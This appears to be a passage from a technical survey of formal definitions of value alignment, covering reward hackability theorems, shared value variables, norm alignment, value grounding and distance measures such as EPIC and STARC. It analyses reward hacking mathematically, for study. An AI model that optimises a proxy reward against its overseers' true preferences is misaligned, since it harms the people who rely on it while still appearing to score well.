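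Ignoring bad policies does not by itself avoid the problem, because the theorem covers any set that contains all small variations on some policy. Such sets include the policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, and those that are nearly deterministic. Skalse's later post on the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the policies close to a given starting policy.

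*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that also covers differences in belief. Suppose A and H share a reward function but disagree about how likely each action is to lead to each state. On the same rich sets of policies, unless one of them values all the policies equally, they either rank all the policies identically or strictly disagree about some pair. Even an A with exactly H's values can therefore rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from H.

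### Finite sets and simplification

More pairs of utility functions can be unhackable when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If H values each clean room at 1 and the proxy gives 1, 1 and 0, the pair is unhackable. If the proxy gives 1, 0 and 0, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while H prefers the reverse. A proxy of 1, 1 and 1 is unhackable when H's values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if H's value for the kitchen rises to 3, because H would then rather have a clean kitchen than a clean attic and bedroom.

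With randomisation, the rankings disagree even for the first pair. If the robot cleans the attic and kitchen with probability 90% and otherwise does nothing, the gamble is worth 1.8 to H and 0.9 on the proxy. Cleaning just the attic for certain is worth 1 on both, so H prefers the gamble but the proxy ranks it lower.

According to the paper's theorem on finite sets, every reward function has a partner that is unhackable with it but neither trivial nor equivalent to it. We can find a partner for R₁ by changing its rewards gradually towards −R₁, which reverses every preference. A strict preference must pass through a tie before it reverses, and the reward function at the first tie is the partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found a gap in this theorem. If there are only two policies and they have unequal value, a second reward function can only rank them the same way (equivalent),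 reverse the ranking (hackable) or rank them equally (trivial). The same holds whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, so the theorem has to exclude that case.

Skalse and colleagues call R₂ a *simplification* of R₁, and R₁ a *refinement* of R₂, if R₂ only removes distinctions that R₁ makes. This requires that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), that J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′), and that R₂ ties at least one pair of policies that R₁ does not. The first two conditions together are the weak form. A proxy satisfies the weak form if it is equivalent to H's reward function or a simplification of it, and the strict form if it is equivalent to H's reward function or a refinement of it.

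Even a finite set of policies may have no simplification other than total indifference. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. Some reward function ranks them in ascending order as π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁, π₁₀, where the first digit is the action in state 0 and the second is the action in state 1. Another ties the first two, giving expected returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. But none ties only the middle two, and tying any three ties all four. Because the returns of all the policies depend on the same few rewards, a designer cannot freely choose which distinctions to drop.

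### Restricted options

Over a rich set of options, A preserves H's ordering exactly only if A has H's preferences or no preferences at all. An A with even a slight preference where H is indifferent fails the test, and so does an A that wants H's worst outcome. The test is therefore of little use for deciding which agents to trust, because it doesn't distinguish between these two.

One reply is that real agents face restricted options. Suppose A chooses only among the four sure outcomes and gambles between w and z. The tie-breaker then fails H only when it must compare y with a gamble whose chance of z is above 40% and at most 50%. If no such gamble is available, H can delegate to the tie-breaker without loss.

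The reply is sound where someone can list the options, but the guarantee may be narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the 2022 definition particularly strict, and proves that its own repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies: the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. If the proxy favours replacing the reference policy with the optimised one, the switch does not make things worse for H. The proof does not cover the policies that training passes through on the way. In the post, Skalse also doubts that the theorem on finite sets will help much in practice, since the partner reward function it provides can be almost the same as the original.

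A different response is to relax the test. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with low proxy return and high true return as evidence of hacking, even though a machine optimising the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy if it is complicated. They suggest ignoring disagreements in which H loses less than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a similar idea to differences in belief, counting only disagreements in which each side prefers its own choice by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two sides' probabilities for what follows an action never differ by more than δ, no disagreement can exceed δ/(1 − γ)². This bound is 100δ when γ is 0.9 and 10,000δ when γ is 0.99, so small errors in belief matter more to an agent that looks further ahead.

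*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that requires only a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy encounters. The proxy doesn't have to preserve the true reward's ordering. This tolerates the tie-breaker and allows for degrees, but it depends heavily on which cases the reference policy encounters. If w, x, y and z are four equally frequent cases, the correlation between H and the spiked agent is about 0.03. If the reference policy never encounters w, the correlation is 1, even though w is the spiked agent's favourite outcome and H's worst.

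## Alignment through shared value variables

Two agents can rank outcomes differently and still want the same things. A manager and an engineer may both want a product to be safe and cheap but disagree about how much to spend on extra safety. Some definitions of alignment therefore compare the agents' *value variables*, the features of the world that their utilities depend on.

Take a list of value variables v₁, …, vₙ, each of which gives every outcome a number. A and H are aligned through this list if

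U_H = F(v₁, …, vₙ) and U_A = G(v₁, …, vₙ)

where F and G both strictly increase in every variable. That means that raising one variable while holding the others fixed always raises both agents' utility. Something that both agents dislike, such as pollution, can go on the list with its sign reversed.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the human this way but gives the machine an objective that depends on only some of the variables. Cross and colleagues require the machine's utility to increase in all of them. They call such a utility function a *tradeoff proxy* because it can differ from H's only in how it trades one variable against another.

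### Dominance

One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as high in every variable and higher in at least one. If o′ dominates o, both agents strictly prefer o′, because raising variables one at a time turns o into o′, and each step raises both utilities.

The definition does not guarantee that H and A agree on any other pair of outcomes. Suppose o is higher in v₁ and o′ is higher in v₂. A utility function with a large enough weight on v₁ and small positive weights on the other variables ranks o above o′. One with a large enough weight on v₂ instead ranks o′ above o. Both functions increase in every variable, so the definition allows H to have the first and A the second.

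The guarantee covers fewer pairs of outcomes as the number of variables grows. If each of n variables is equally likely to favour either of two outcomes, independently of the others, the chance that one outcome dominates the other is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is one half for two variables and 1 in 512 for ten.

The four outcomes w, x, y and z, which H values at 0, 4, 4 and 10, can be described with two variables, a and b. Let U_H = 2a + b, and let the outcomes have these values of (a, b):

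| Outcome | a | b | U_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Every other outcome dominates w, and z dominates every other outcome, but neither x nor y dominates the other. The stretched agent and the tie-breaker prefer the dominating outcome whenever one outcome dominates another, so they count as aligned. The indifferent agent fails because it does not prefer z to w, and the spiked agent fails because it puts w first. The tie-breaker passes only because x and y differ in a and b. If x and y had the same values of a and b, its preference for y would have to come from something outside the list, and it would fail.

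This definition lets A reverse H's preference between two outcomes when neither dominates the other, which the strict form of order-preserving alignment forbids. However, it is tighter than the strict form in that A cannot care about anything outside the list of shared value variables, even to break ties.

When A picks its favourite from a feasible set, no feasible outcome dominates its pick. H can therefore be sure that A could not have improved one variable without worsening another, though A may still have balanced the variables badly.

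The guarantee applies only partly to gambles. Replacing each possible result of a gamble with one that dominates it, at the same probability, produces a gamble that both agents prefer to the original. They may disagree about other choices between gambles, as H and the stretched agent do about the even chance of w or z.

### How much a trade-off can cost H

Let U_H = 2a + b and U_A = a + 2b. Both agents want more of a and more of b, but H cares twice as much about a as about b, while A cares twice as much about b as about a.

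Suppose A has a budget to divide between a and b, so that neither can be negative and a + b ≤ 1. A spends it all on b, choosing (0, 1), which gives H a utility of 1. H's best feasible outcome, (1, 0), would have given it 2, and its worst, (0, 0), would have given it 0. A has therefore taken H half of the way from worst to best, and this fraction stays the same if H's utilities are rescaled. No other way of spending the whole budget is worse for H.

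The outcome depends on the shape of the feasible set. On the quarter disc a² + b² ≤ 1, where each extra unit of b requires giving up more a than the last, A picks about (0.45, 0.89). This gives H a utility of 4/√5 (about 1.79), exactly 80% of its maximum of √5 (about 2.24).

The budget has a straight edge, so A picks the endpoint (0, 1) however slightly it favours b, even if U_A = a + 1.01b. The disc has a curved edge, so A's pick shifts gradually as its weights change. For linear utilities on the disc, the fraction of its maximum utility that H gets is the cosine of the angle between the two agents' weight vectors, here (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8.

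Even with a curved edge, H can lose almost all of its achievable utility if the two agents' weights differ greatly. If U_H = 100a + b and U_A = a + 100b, A's choice gives H 1% of its maximum utility on the budget and about 2% on the disc. The two agents still count as aligned through shared variables, because the definition puts no limit on the weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Cross and colleagues, prove general results about how much H can lose when A omits variables or weighs them differently.

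### Logical properties

For a fixed list of variables, two agents are aligned exactly when both their utilities strictly increase in every listed variable. The relation is therefore symmetric and transitive. But transitivity only guarantees that the agents agree when one outcome is at least as high in every variable and higher in at least one. If an agent with utility 100a + b delegates to one with utility a + b, which delegates to one with utility a + 100b, all three are aligned with each other, even though the last agent reverses the first agent's priorities.

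An agent outside the group is not aligned even with itself. Suppose H prefers a room at 21°C. Its utility rises with temperature up to 21°C and then falls, so temperature cannot be on the list of value variables. Closeness to 21°C can be on the list, but then an agent A that prefers 18°C does not qualify.

Rescaling either agent's utilities doesn't change whether the two agents count as aligned, and neither does changing the units of a single variable or replacing income with its logarithm. The definition doesn't measure degrees of alignment.

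A looser condition requires only that the two agents never want to change the same variable in opposite directions. If utilities are weighted sums, this means that no variable has a positive weight for one agent and a negative weight for the other. A may still care about variables that H does not. The condition is symmetric and, for weighted sums, reflexive, but it is not transitive. If H₁ wants more of a and H₂ wants less of it, an agent that cares about nothing, or only about another variable b, is compatible with both, although H₁ and H₂ are not compatible with each other.

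Two agents can be compatible in this sense even when one's choices give the other its worst possible result. For example, if U_H = a and U_A = b, no variable raises one agent's utility while lowering the other's. But if A controls the budget, it spends everything on b, and H gets a utility of 0.

### Which variables are basic

The same world can be described with different variables. Suppose that a and b are the incomes of two people. An equally complete description gives their total income, s = a + b, and the gap between them, d = a − b. Substituting a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2 gives

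U_H = 1.5s + 0.5d and U_A = 1.5s − 0.5d

H now wants a larger d and A wants a smaller one. Although neither agent's preferences have changed, the two are aligned on the list (a, b) but fail even the looser condition on the list (s, d).

The choice of list also changes which pairs of outcomes are dominated. On the first list, neither of the income pairs (1, 1) and (2.5, 0) dominates the other, because moving from (1, 1) to (2.5, 0) makes the first person richer and the second poorer. On the second list, (2.5, 0) dominates because both its total and its gap are larger. H prefers (2.5, 0), with a utility of 5 against 3, while A prefers (1, 1), with a utility of 3 against 2.5.

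*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal presentation of the paper by Cross and colleagues, acknowledges that a utility function can be split into variables in many ways. It suggests, as one option, letting each variable be one person's utility function. A then counts as aligned if it favours any change that benefits someone and harms no one, and the weights set how much each person's utility counts relative to the others'.

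With complete freedom to choose the list, any two agents can be made to count as aligned. Define two variables from their utilities:

p = (2U_H − U_A)/3 and q = (2U_A − U_H)/3

Let p = (2U_H − U_A)/3 and q = (2U_A − U_H)/3. Then U_H = 2p + q and U_A = p + 2q, so both utilities increase in both variables, even if A wants the exact opposite of what H wants. If U_A = −U_H, then p = U_H and q = −U_H, so p can rise only if q falls. No outcome then dominates any other, so the guarantee that the agents agree on dominated pairs holds trivially. Conversely, if the variables are U_H + U_A and U_H − U_A, any two agents fail to meet the definition, because U_H increases in the second variable while U_A decreases in it.

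The definition therefore has content only if something other than the two utility functions determines the list. Requiring the variables to be able to vary independently would rule out the trick for exact opponents, but it would not decide between the two incomes (a and b) and their total and gap (s and d), since each pair can vary freely. A better guide is what H considers its reasons for its preferences. An H that cares about each person's welfare has reason to use a and b, while an H that cares about total output and rank has reason to use s and d. These two could have identical preferences over outcomes, so no one could tell from their choices which list to use.

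### Norms and paths

Researchers in multi-agent systems, who study how autonomous programs and people interact, usually take the list of values as given. Some then ask whether a rule of behaviour, or *norm*, promotes a particular value.

In the model of Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, actions move the world from one state to another. For each value v, an agent has a preference Prf_v(s, s′) between −1 and 1, which is positive if moving from state s to state s′ is an improvement with respect to v. A norm changes which states the actions lead to. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference over all steps of all paths that are possible under the norm:

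Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf_v(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

One application is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each get 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. One norm imposes no tax, another taxes all gains at one third, and another takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9 and nothing from smaller gains. The value is equality, and one measure of a step towards it is the fall in the relative gap between the players' accumulated gains x and y, |x − y|/max(x, y).

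Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and only the second player defects in the next:

| Norm | Gains after round 1 | Gains after round 2 | Relative gap | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Flat tax of one third | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Graduated tax | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.57 | −0.29 |

The flat tax makes no difference because it shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues found the same order in ten-round simulations with 20,000 sampled paths. Whenever one player always took the same action and the other chose at random, the graduated tax aligned best with equality on this measure, and the other two norms tied. When both players chose at random, all three norms tied. The result also depended on how the agent interpreted equality. For example, if it favoured equality only when its own gains did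 not fall, the graduated tax often lost its advantage.

This measure scores changes in equality, so the scores along a path add up to the difference in equality between its start and its end. A path that passes through extreme inequality and returns to where it began scores zero, as does a path on which nothing happens. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, but they leave measuring this to future work.

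The self-driving car example in *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) illustrates a related difficulty. Always driving slowly keeps the car in a safe state and scores 0 for safety, while a norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a car that stayed in the accident state forever would also score 0, because its state would never change.

Barez and Torr also average preferences within each path before averaging across paths, which can change whether a norm counts as aligned when the paths differ in length. Suppose one path has a single step with preference 1 and another has three steps with preference −0.5 each. Sierra and colleagues' formula gives (1 − 1.5)/4 = −0.125, so the norm counts as misaligned. Averaging within each path first gives (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, so it counts as aligned.

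Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, avoid the problem of the unchanging state by scoring equality after each step as 1 − 2|x − y|/(x + y), where x and y are the two players' gains. The score is 1 if the gains are equal and −1 if one player has everything, so a society that stays equal gets the top score at every step.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) points out that this line of work does not compare one agent's values with another's. One could adapt the measures by treating A's behaviour as the norm and using H's preferences. The score would then show how well A's behaviour promotes one of H's values, according to H's preferences. But U_A does not appear in the formula, so the score would not show whether A shares the value or promotes it for some other reason, which matters once circumstances change.

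In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. They cite the work on norms as an example of a distinct notion also called value alignment.

### What a value means and how much it counts

Two agents can claim to value fairness but mean different things by it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates the meaning of values from their importance. A *grounding function* gives each option a list of numbers, one per value, measuring how far the option promotes that value. An agent's *value system* is its ranking of the options, based on those numbers. An aggregation function represents the ranking by combining each option's numbers into a single number.

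The paper's example is a choice between two routes. The values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. Both are scored as negative numbers because less time and less fuel are better. The route through the city centre scores (−1.8, −2.0) and the motorway scores (−2.1, −1.2). For a traveller who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway. This traveller takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency has the larger weight, because the fuel saved outweighs the time lost.

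A second traveller, who gives time a weight of 3 and fuel a weight of 1, scores the city route at −7.4 and the motorway at −7.5, and so takes the city route. The definition allows the two travellers to disagree because they share both variables and neither route is better on both. The motorway is 0.3 worse on time and 0.8 better on fuel, so a traveller prefers the city route when the ratio of the time weight to the fuel weight exceeds 8/3.

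The paper warns that weights depend on the units of measurement. If someone converts the times from hours to minutes without adjusting the weights, the first traveller's scores become −218 and −253.2, and the city route scores higher. Saying that efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability is therefore meaningless unless the units are known.

Under this scheme, A can differ from H in its grounding or in its weights. For example, one agent might take fairness to mean a balance of give and take, while the other takes it to mean an equal division of work. If one flatmate has done another a large favour, the two groundings may recommend different ways of sharing the chores. If A and H ground fairness in these different ways, they do not share a variable, even if both call it fairness.

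To learn value systems from behaviour, the paper assumes that all agents share roughly the same grounding, that each agent's aggregation function is a weighted sum, and that no agent wants less of any value. It argues that a shared grounding is realistic in some settings, such as medicine, where societies largely agree on what autonomy or beneficence means. Under these assumptions, all agents with positive weights are aligned through shared variables, and agents with some zero weights still satisfy the looser condition. Agents therefore differ only in their weights, and the definition requires only that these be positive.

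Grounding may also be harder than the route example suggests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that many values are not observable features of an option. For instance, to judge whether an action is helpful, one has to estimate the goals of the person it is meant to help and then judge whether the action advanced them.

### Values that have no common measure

A weighted sum implies that enough of one value always makes up for a loss of another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no fact about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Its example is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the person cannot compare the two options, their preferences are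 incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

Dominance doesn't require weights, so a person who hasn't ranked staying against emigrating can still prefer a third country that is freer and richer than both. If H prefers one outcome to another only when the first dominates the second, every A that shares H's variables is aligned with H in the strict form, because A agrees with all of H's preferences. But if A has a utility function, it also ranks staying against emigrating, and it may act on a trade-off that H has never accepted.

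H's weights may also be imprecise. Suppose H is sure only that a unit of a is worth between 1.5 and 3 units of b, and prefers one outcome to another only if it is better at every rate in that range. H then prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), but cannot compare (1, 0) with (0, 2.5). A agrees with all of H's preferences if its utility is 2a + b, because its rate of 2 lies within the range, but not if its utility is a + 2b, because it then prefers (0, 1) to (1, 0).

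One reply to the objection is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices reveal their weights. Someone who emigrates, for example, has in effect given political freedom a weight. But a person who cannot compare the options also has to pick one, so the choice alone does not show that they had any weights.

Another reply is to judge values by their consequences. Sierra and colleagues remark that this view eventually commits one to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them. A pluralist can deny that it requires commensurability, because one can judge every outcome by freedom and by security without having an overall verdict on every pair of outcomes.

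The more modest defence is that weights are a useful approximation. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* hypothesises that weighted sums can represent the results of human deliberation precisely enough for artificial agents, without claiming that people reason this way, and leaves the test in real settings to future work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* partly agrees, allowing that utility functions can be approximate representations and that learning them may suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. The dispute is then over how widely the approximation holds, and much of the literature is too vague about values to help settle it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on the objection and reviews 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

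*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately on each value, combines the results as far as the context allows, and then decides, possibly with some options still unranked. Because the second stage depends on context, the same person may trade privacy for convenience when shopping but refuse to do so at the doctor's. If A learned H's weights while H was shopping, A would share H's value variables in both settings but make the wrong trade at the doctor's.

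## Degree of alignment as a distance between utility functions

Most of the definitions so far only sort agents into aligned and not aligned. A distance between utility functions allows for degrees of alignment, but it has to measure how far apart the preferences are, regardless of which numbers represent them, because two utility functions for the same preferences can differ by any amount and two for opposite preferences can be almost equal. If H's utilities are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.1 and A's are the negatives of these, A wants the opposite of what H wants, but the numbers differ by at most 0.2.

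### Normalising before measuring

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) fixes this by normalising both utility functions before comparing them. In a delegation game, several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then play a game with one another. For a principal H and its agent A, the paper defines *individual alignment* in three steps.

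1. Subtract a constant c(U) from all of an agent's utilities. The rule for choosing the constant has to follow any change of scale, so that c(aU + b) = a·c(U) + b. The mean of the utilities satisfies this, and so does the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
2. Divide the result by its length m(U − c(U)), where m is a *norm*, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The normalised function, U*, then has length 1. An agent that is indifferent to everything has only zeros after the first step, and these stay as zeros.
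3. Compare the two normalised functions using the same norm:

IA = 1 − ½·m(U_H* − U_A*)

Two lists of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so IA lies between 0 and 1.

Sourbut and colleagues list five requirements for their measures, two of which determine what individual alignment means. D2 requires that alignment be perfect exactly when A and H have identical preferences over gambles, and that misalignment be perfect exactly when their preferences are opposite. D5 requires that the score stay the same if the utility functions change but each agent's preferences do not.

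D5 follows from the first two steps. If U′ = aU + b with a positive, then U′ − c(U′) = a(U − c(U)), and dividing by the length cancels a. All utility functions that represent the same preferences therefore have the same normalised form. Conversely, two functions with the same normalised form differ only by a positive affine transformation, so a distance of 0 means identical preferences. This also proves half of D2.

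For the other half of D2, opposite preferences give normalised functions U* and −U*, which are 2 apart, so IA is 0. The paper requires the norm to be *strictly convex* so that only opposite preferences score 0. In a strictly convex norm, the length of a sum of two lists equals the sum of their lengths only when the lists point in the same direction. The proof excludes agents that are indifferent to everything, because the preferences of two such agents are both identical and opposite.

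### The link with correlation

The most familiar strictly convex norm is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. With this norm and the mean as the constant, individual alignment depends only on the correlation ρ between the two agents' utilities.

The correlation is the sum of the products of the centred utilities, divided by the product of their lengths. Since both normalised functions are centred and have length 1, ρ is simply the sum of the products of their entries, U_H*·U_A*. Expanding the square gives

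m(U_H* − U_A*)² = 1 + 1 − 2U_H*·U_A* = 2 − 2ρ

Half the square root of this is √((1 − ρ)/2), so

IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

For example, H's utilities have a mean of 4.5, so centring turns them into −4.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 5.5, with a length of √51. The stretched agent's utilities become −6.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, with a length of √59. The products of the matching entries sum to 47, so ρ = 47/√(51 × 59), or about 0.86, and IA is about 0.73.

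The table gives the scores of all four candidates and adds two more agents. The unrelated agent cares only about having y rather than x, and the reversed agent wants the opposite of what H wants.

| Agent | Utilities for w, x, y, z | Correlation with H | IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | 0, 4, 5, 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Stretched agent | 0, 8, 8, 10 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Indifferent agent | 7, 7, 7, 7 | undefined | 0.50 |
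| Spiked agent | 11, 4, 4, 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated agent | 5, 4, 6, 5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Reversed agent | 0, −4, −4, −10 | −1 | 0 |

The tie-breaker scores higher than the stretched agent on this measure, although it passes only the strict ranking test and the stretched agent passes all three. This is because the measure takes gambles into account, and the stretched agent disagrees with H about many more of them. Nascimento's measure of near-agreement puts the two agents in the same order, with 1 for the tie-breaker and 4 for the stretched agent.

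Because of the square root, the score falls quickly when the correlation first drops below 1. A correlation of 0.99 gives an alignment of 0.93, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.78.

The measure is reflexive, symmetric, stable under rescaling and a matter of degree. It is not transitive, but the shortfall 1 − IA obeys the triangle inequality, so the shortfall between the two ends of a chain of agents is at most the sum of the shortfalls along it. If A scores 0.9 with H, and a third agent scores 0.9 with A, the third agent scores at least 0.8 with H. Long chains have no useful guarantee, because a score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5° between the two normalised functions, and sixteen steps of this size can lead from H's preferences to their exact opposite.

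### The choice of norm

Other norms give different scores, and some violate D2. Suppose we centre each function on its midpoint and measure its length by its largest absolute entry. Dividing by this max norm rescales every utility function to run from −1 to 1. H becomes −1, −0.2, −0.2, 1 and the spiked agent becomes 1, −1, −1, 0.71. They differ by 2 at w, so the spiked agent scores 0, the same as the reversed agent, even though it shares H's preference for z over x. Under this norm, any agent whose favourite is H's worst outcome scores 0, whatever utilities it assigns to the other outcomes.

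The max norm allows this because it is not strictly convex. An appendix to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* shows that normalising with one norm and comparing with another can be even worse. Suppose H has utilities −1, 0, 1, normalised by the max norm, and distance is Euclidean. The exact opposite, 1, 0, −1, is about 2.83 away from H, but an agent with utilities 1, 1, −1 is 3 away and so counts as more misaligned than the opposite.

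Even norms that roughly agree can give noticeably different scores. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road for their passenger. The paper uses the max norm here to simplify the arithmetic, and the cars' alignment with their passengers comes to 1/3 for the first and 5/6 for the second. With the Euclidean norm and mean-centring, the same payoffs give about 0.24 and 0.90. Both norms rank the second car higher, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which norm produced it.

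### Whether indifference deserves one half

The indifferent agent scores 0.5 with every H that has any preferences, because its normalised function is all zeros and every other normalised function is at distance 1 from zero. This equals the score of an agent whose correlation with H is 0.5 and is higher than the unrelated agent's score of 0.29.

Whether this gap is acceptable depends on what the score is for. It makes sense if H wants to predict conflict, because the unrelated agent would work to replace x with y and might resist H's attempts to do something else, while the indifferent agent would not resist anything.

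The gap of 0.21 is harder to defend if H wants to know whether to delegate. Suppose A has to choose between two of the four outcomes, each of the six pairs is equally likely, and A tosses a coin when it is indifferent. The indifferent agent gives H an average utility of 4.5. The unrelated agent also gives H an average of 4.5, since it wrongly picks w over x and y over z but rightly picks y over w and z over x. The two agents serve H equally well in these choices, so a measure of how safely H can delegate should not place them 0.21 apart.

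Measuring the angle between the normalised functions removes the gap. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) mentions such a distance and treats a function of all zeros as being at a right angle to every other function. Dividing the angle by 180° and subtracting the result from 1 gives both the indifferent agent and the unrelated agent a score of 0.5. The tie-breaker then scores 0.96, the stretched agent 0.83 and the spiked agent 0.51. This version still satisfies D2 and D5, so those two requirements do not determine what score an indifferent agent should get.

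### Reward functions that look different but agree

For agents that make a series of choices, two reward functions can rank all policies identically even if neither is a shifted and scaled version of the other, so a distance between reward functions must account for more than shifting and scaling.

Suppose an agent travels from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, where it stays, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One reward function gives 10 for the step from the midpoint to the goal and 0 for everything else. Another gives 9 for reaching the midpoint from the start, 0 for the step to the goal, −10 for turning back from the midpoint to the start, and −1 for each step spent waiting at the midpoint. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first function and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the second. Every policy has the same expected return under both functions, even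 though they reward different steps.

The second function comes from the first by *potential shaping*. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere. Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the initial state s₀ and not on the policy.

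*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies under any transition dynamics, provided the states, actions and discount factor stay the same.

Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces each reward function by a canonical version:

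C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A (not the agent), all drawn independently from fixed distributions. The formula adjusts each reward for the average reward of leaving s′ and of leaving s. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term and the average reward for leaving s fall by the same amount. These changes cancel because the formula subtracts that average. The last term removes constant shifts.

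EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical versions over a *coverage distribution* of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance equals 1 − IA when IA uses the Euclidean norm, so EPIC adds only the canonical step to the method for one-off choices.

Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions directly because an agent can behave well even when its reward function is wrong. In their example, a user prefers A to B to C, but the machine has learned to prefer A to C to B. While A is available, the machine chooses it, and its behaviour looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's least favourite. Similarly, two of their reward functions for a small grid have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but not if the agent might slip off the path into a cliff. The EPIC distance between these two functions is 0.27.

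They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits *regret*, the return that H loses because A optimises a different reward function. If π_H and π_A are the optimal policies for H's and A's reward functions, then

J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A) ≤ 16K·‖R_H‖·D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_H‖ is the Euclidean size of H's reward function. K is a number large enough that neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution samples it. The loss therefore shrinks to zero with the distance, but the constant can be enormous. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, the paper's general guarantee for K is only that 4,096 is large enough.

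### What STARC's bounds guarantee

EPIC ignores the environment's transition probabilities, so it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in that environment. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for arriving in one and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for arriving in either. Skalse and colleagues therefore also disregard changes that move reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward. Two reward functions rank policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by such changes, potential shaping and positive scaling.

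STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the same three stages of canonicalising, normalising and measuring. One way to canonicalise is to pick any policy π, such as acting at random, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the value of taking a once and then following π, minus the value of following π from the start. This removes both shaping and the redistribution of reward. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically, which is the counterpart of D2's condition for perfect alignment.

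Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on H's worst loss. Call a policy change *endorsed* by A if A's expected return does not fall. Under the upper bound, which they call *soundness*, H's loss from any endorsed change is at most

U × (H's best return − H's worst return) × d

where d is the STARC distance and the constant U does not depend on the reward functions. Under the lower bound, or *completeness*, some endorsed change costs H at least L × (H's best return − H's worst return) × d, for a positive constant L.

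A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties lies between fixed multiples of a STARC distance, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that no substantially better measure is possible. This conclusion depends on their definition of regret, which covers every pair of policies that A might switch between. They call this definition fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might permit more tolerant measures.

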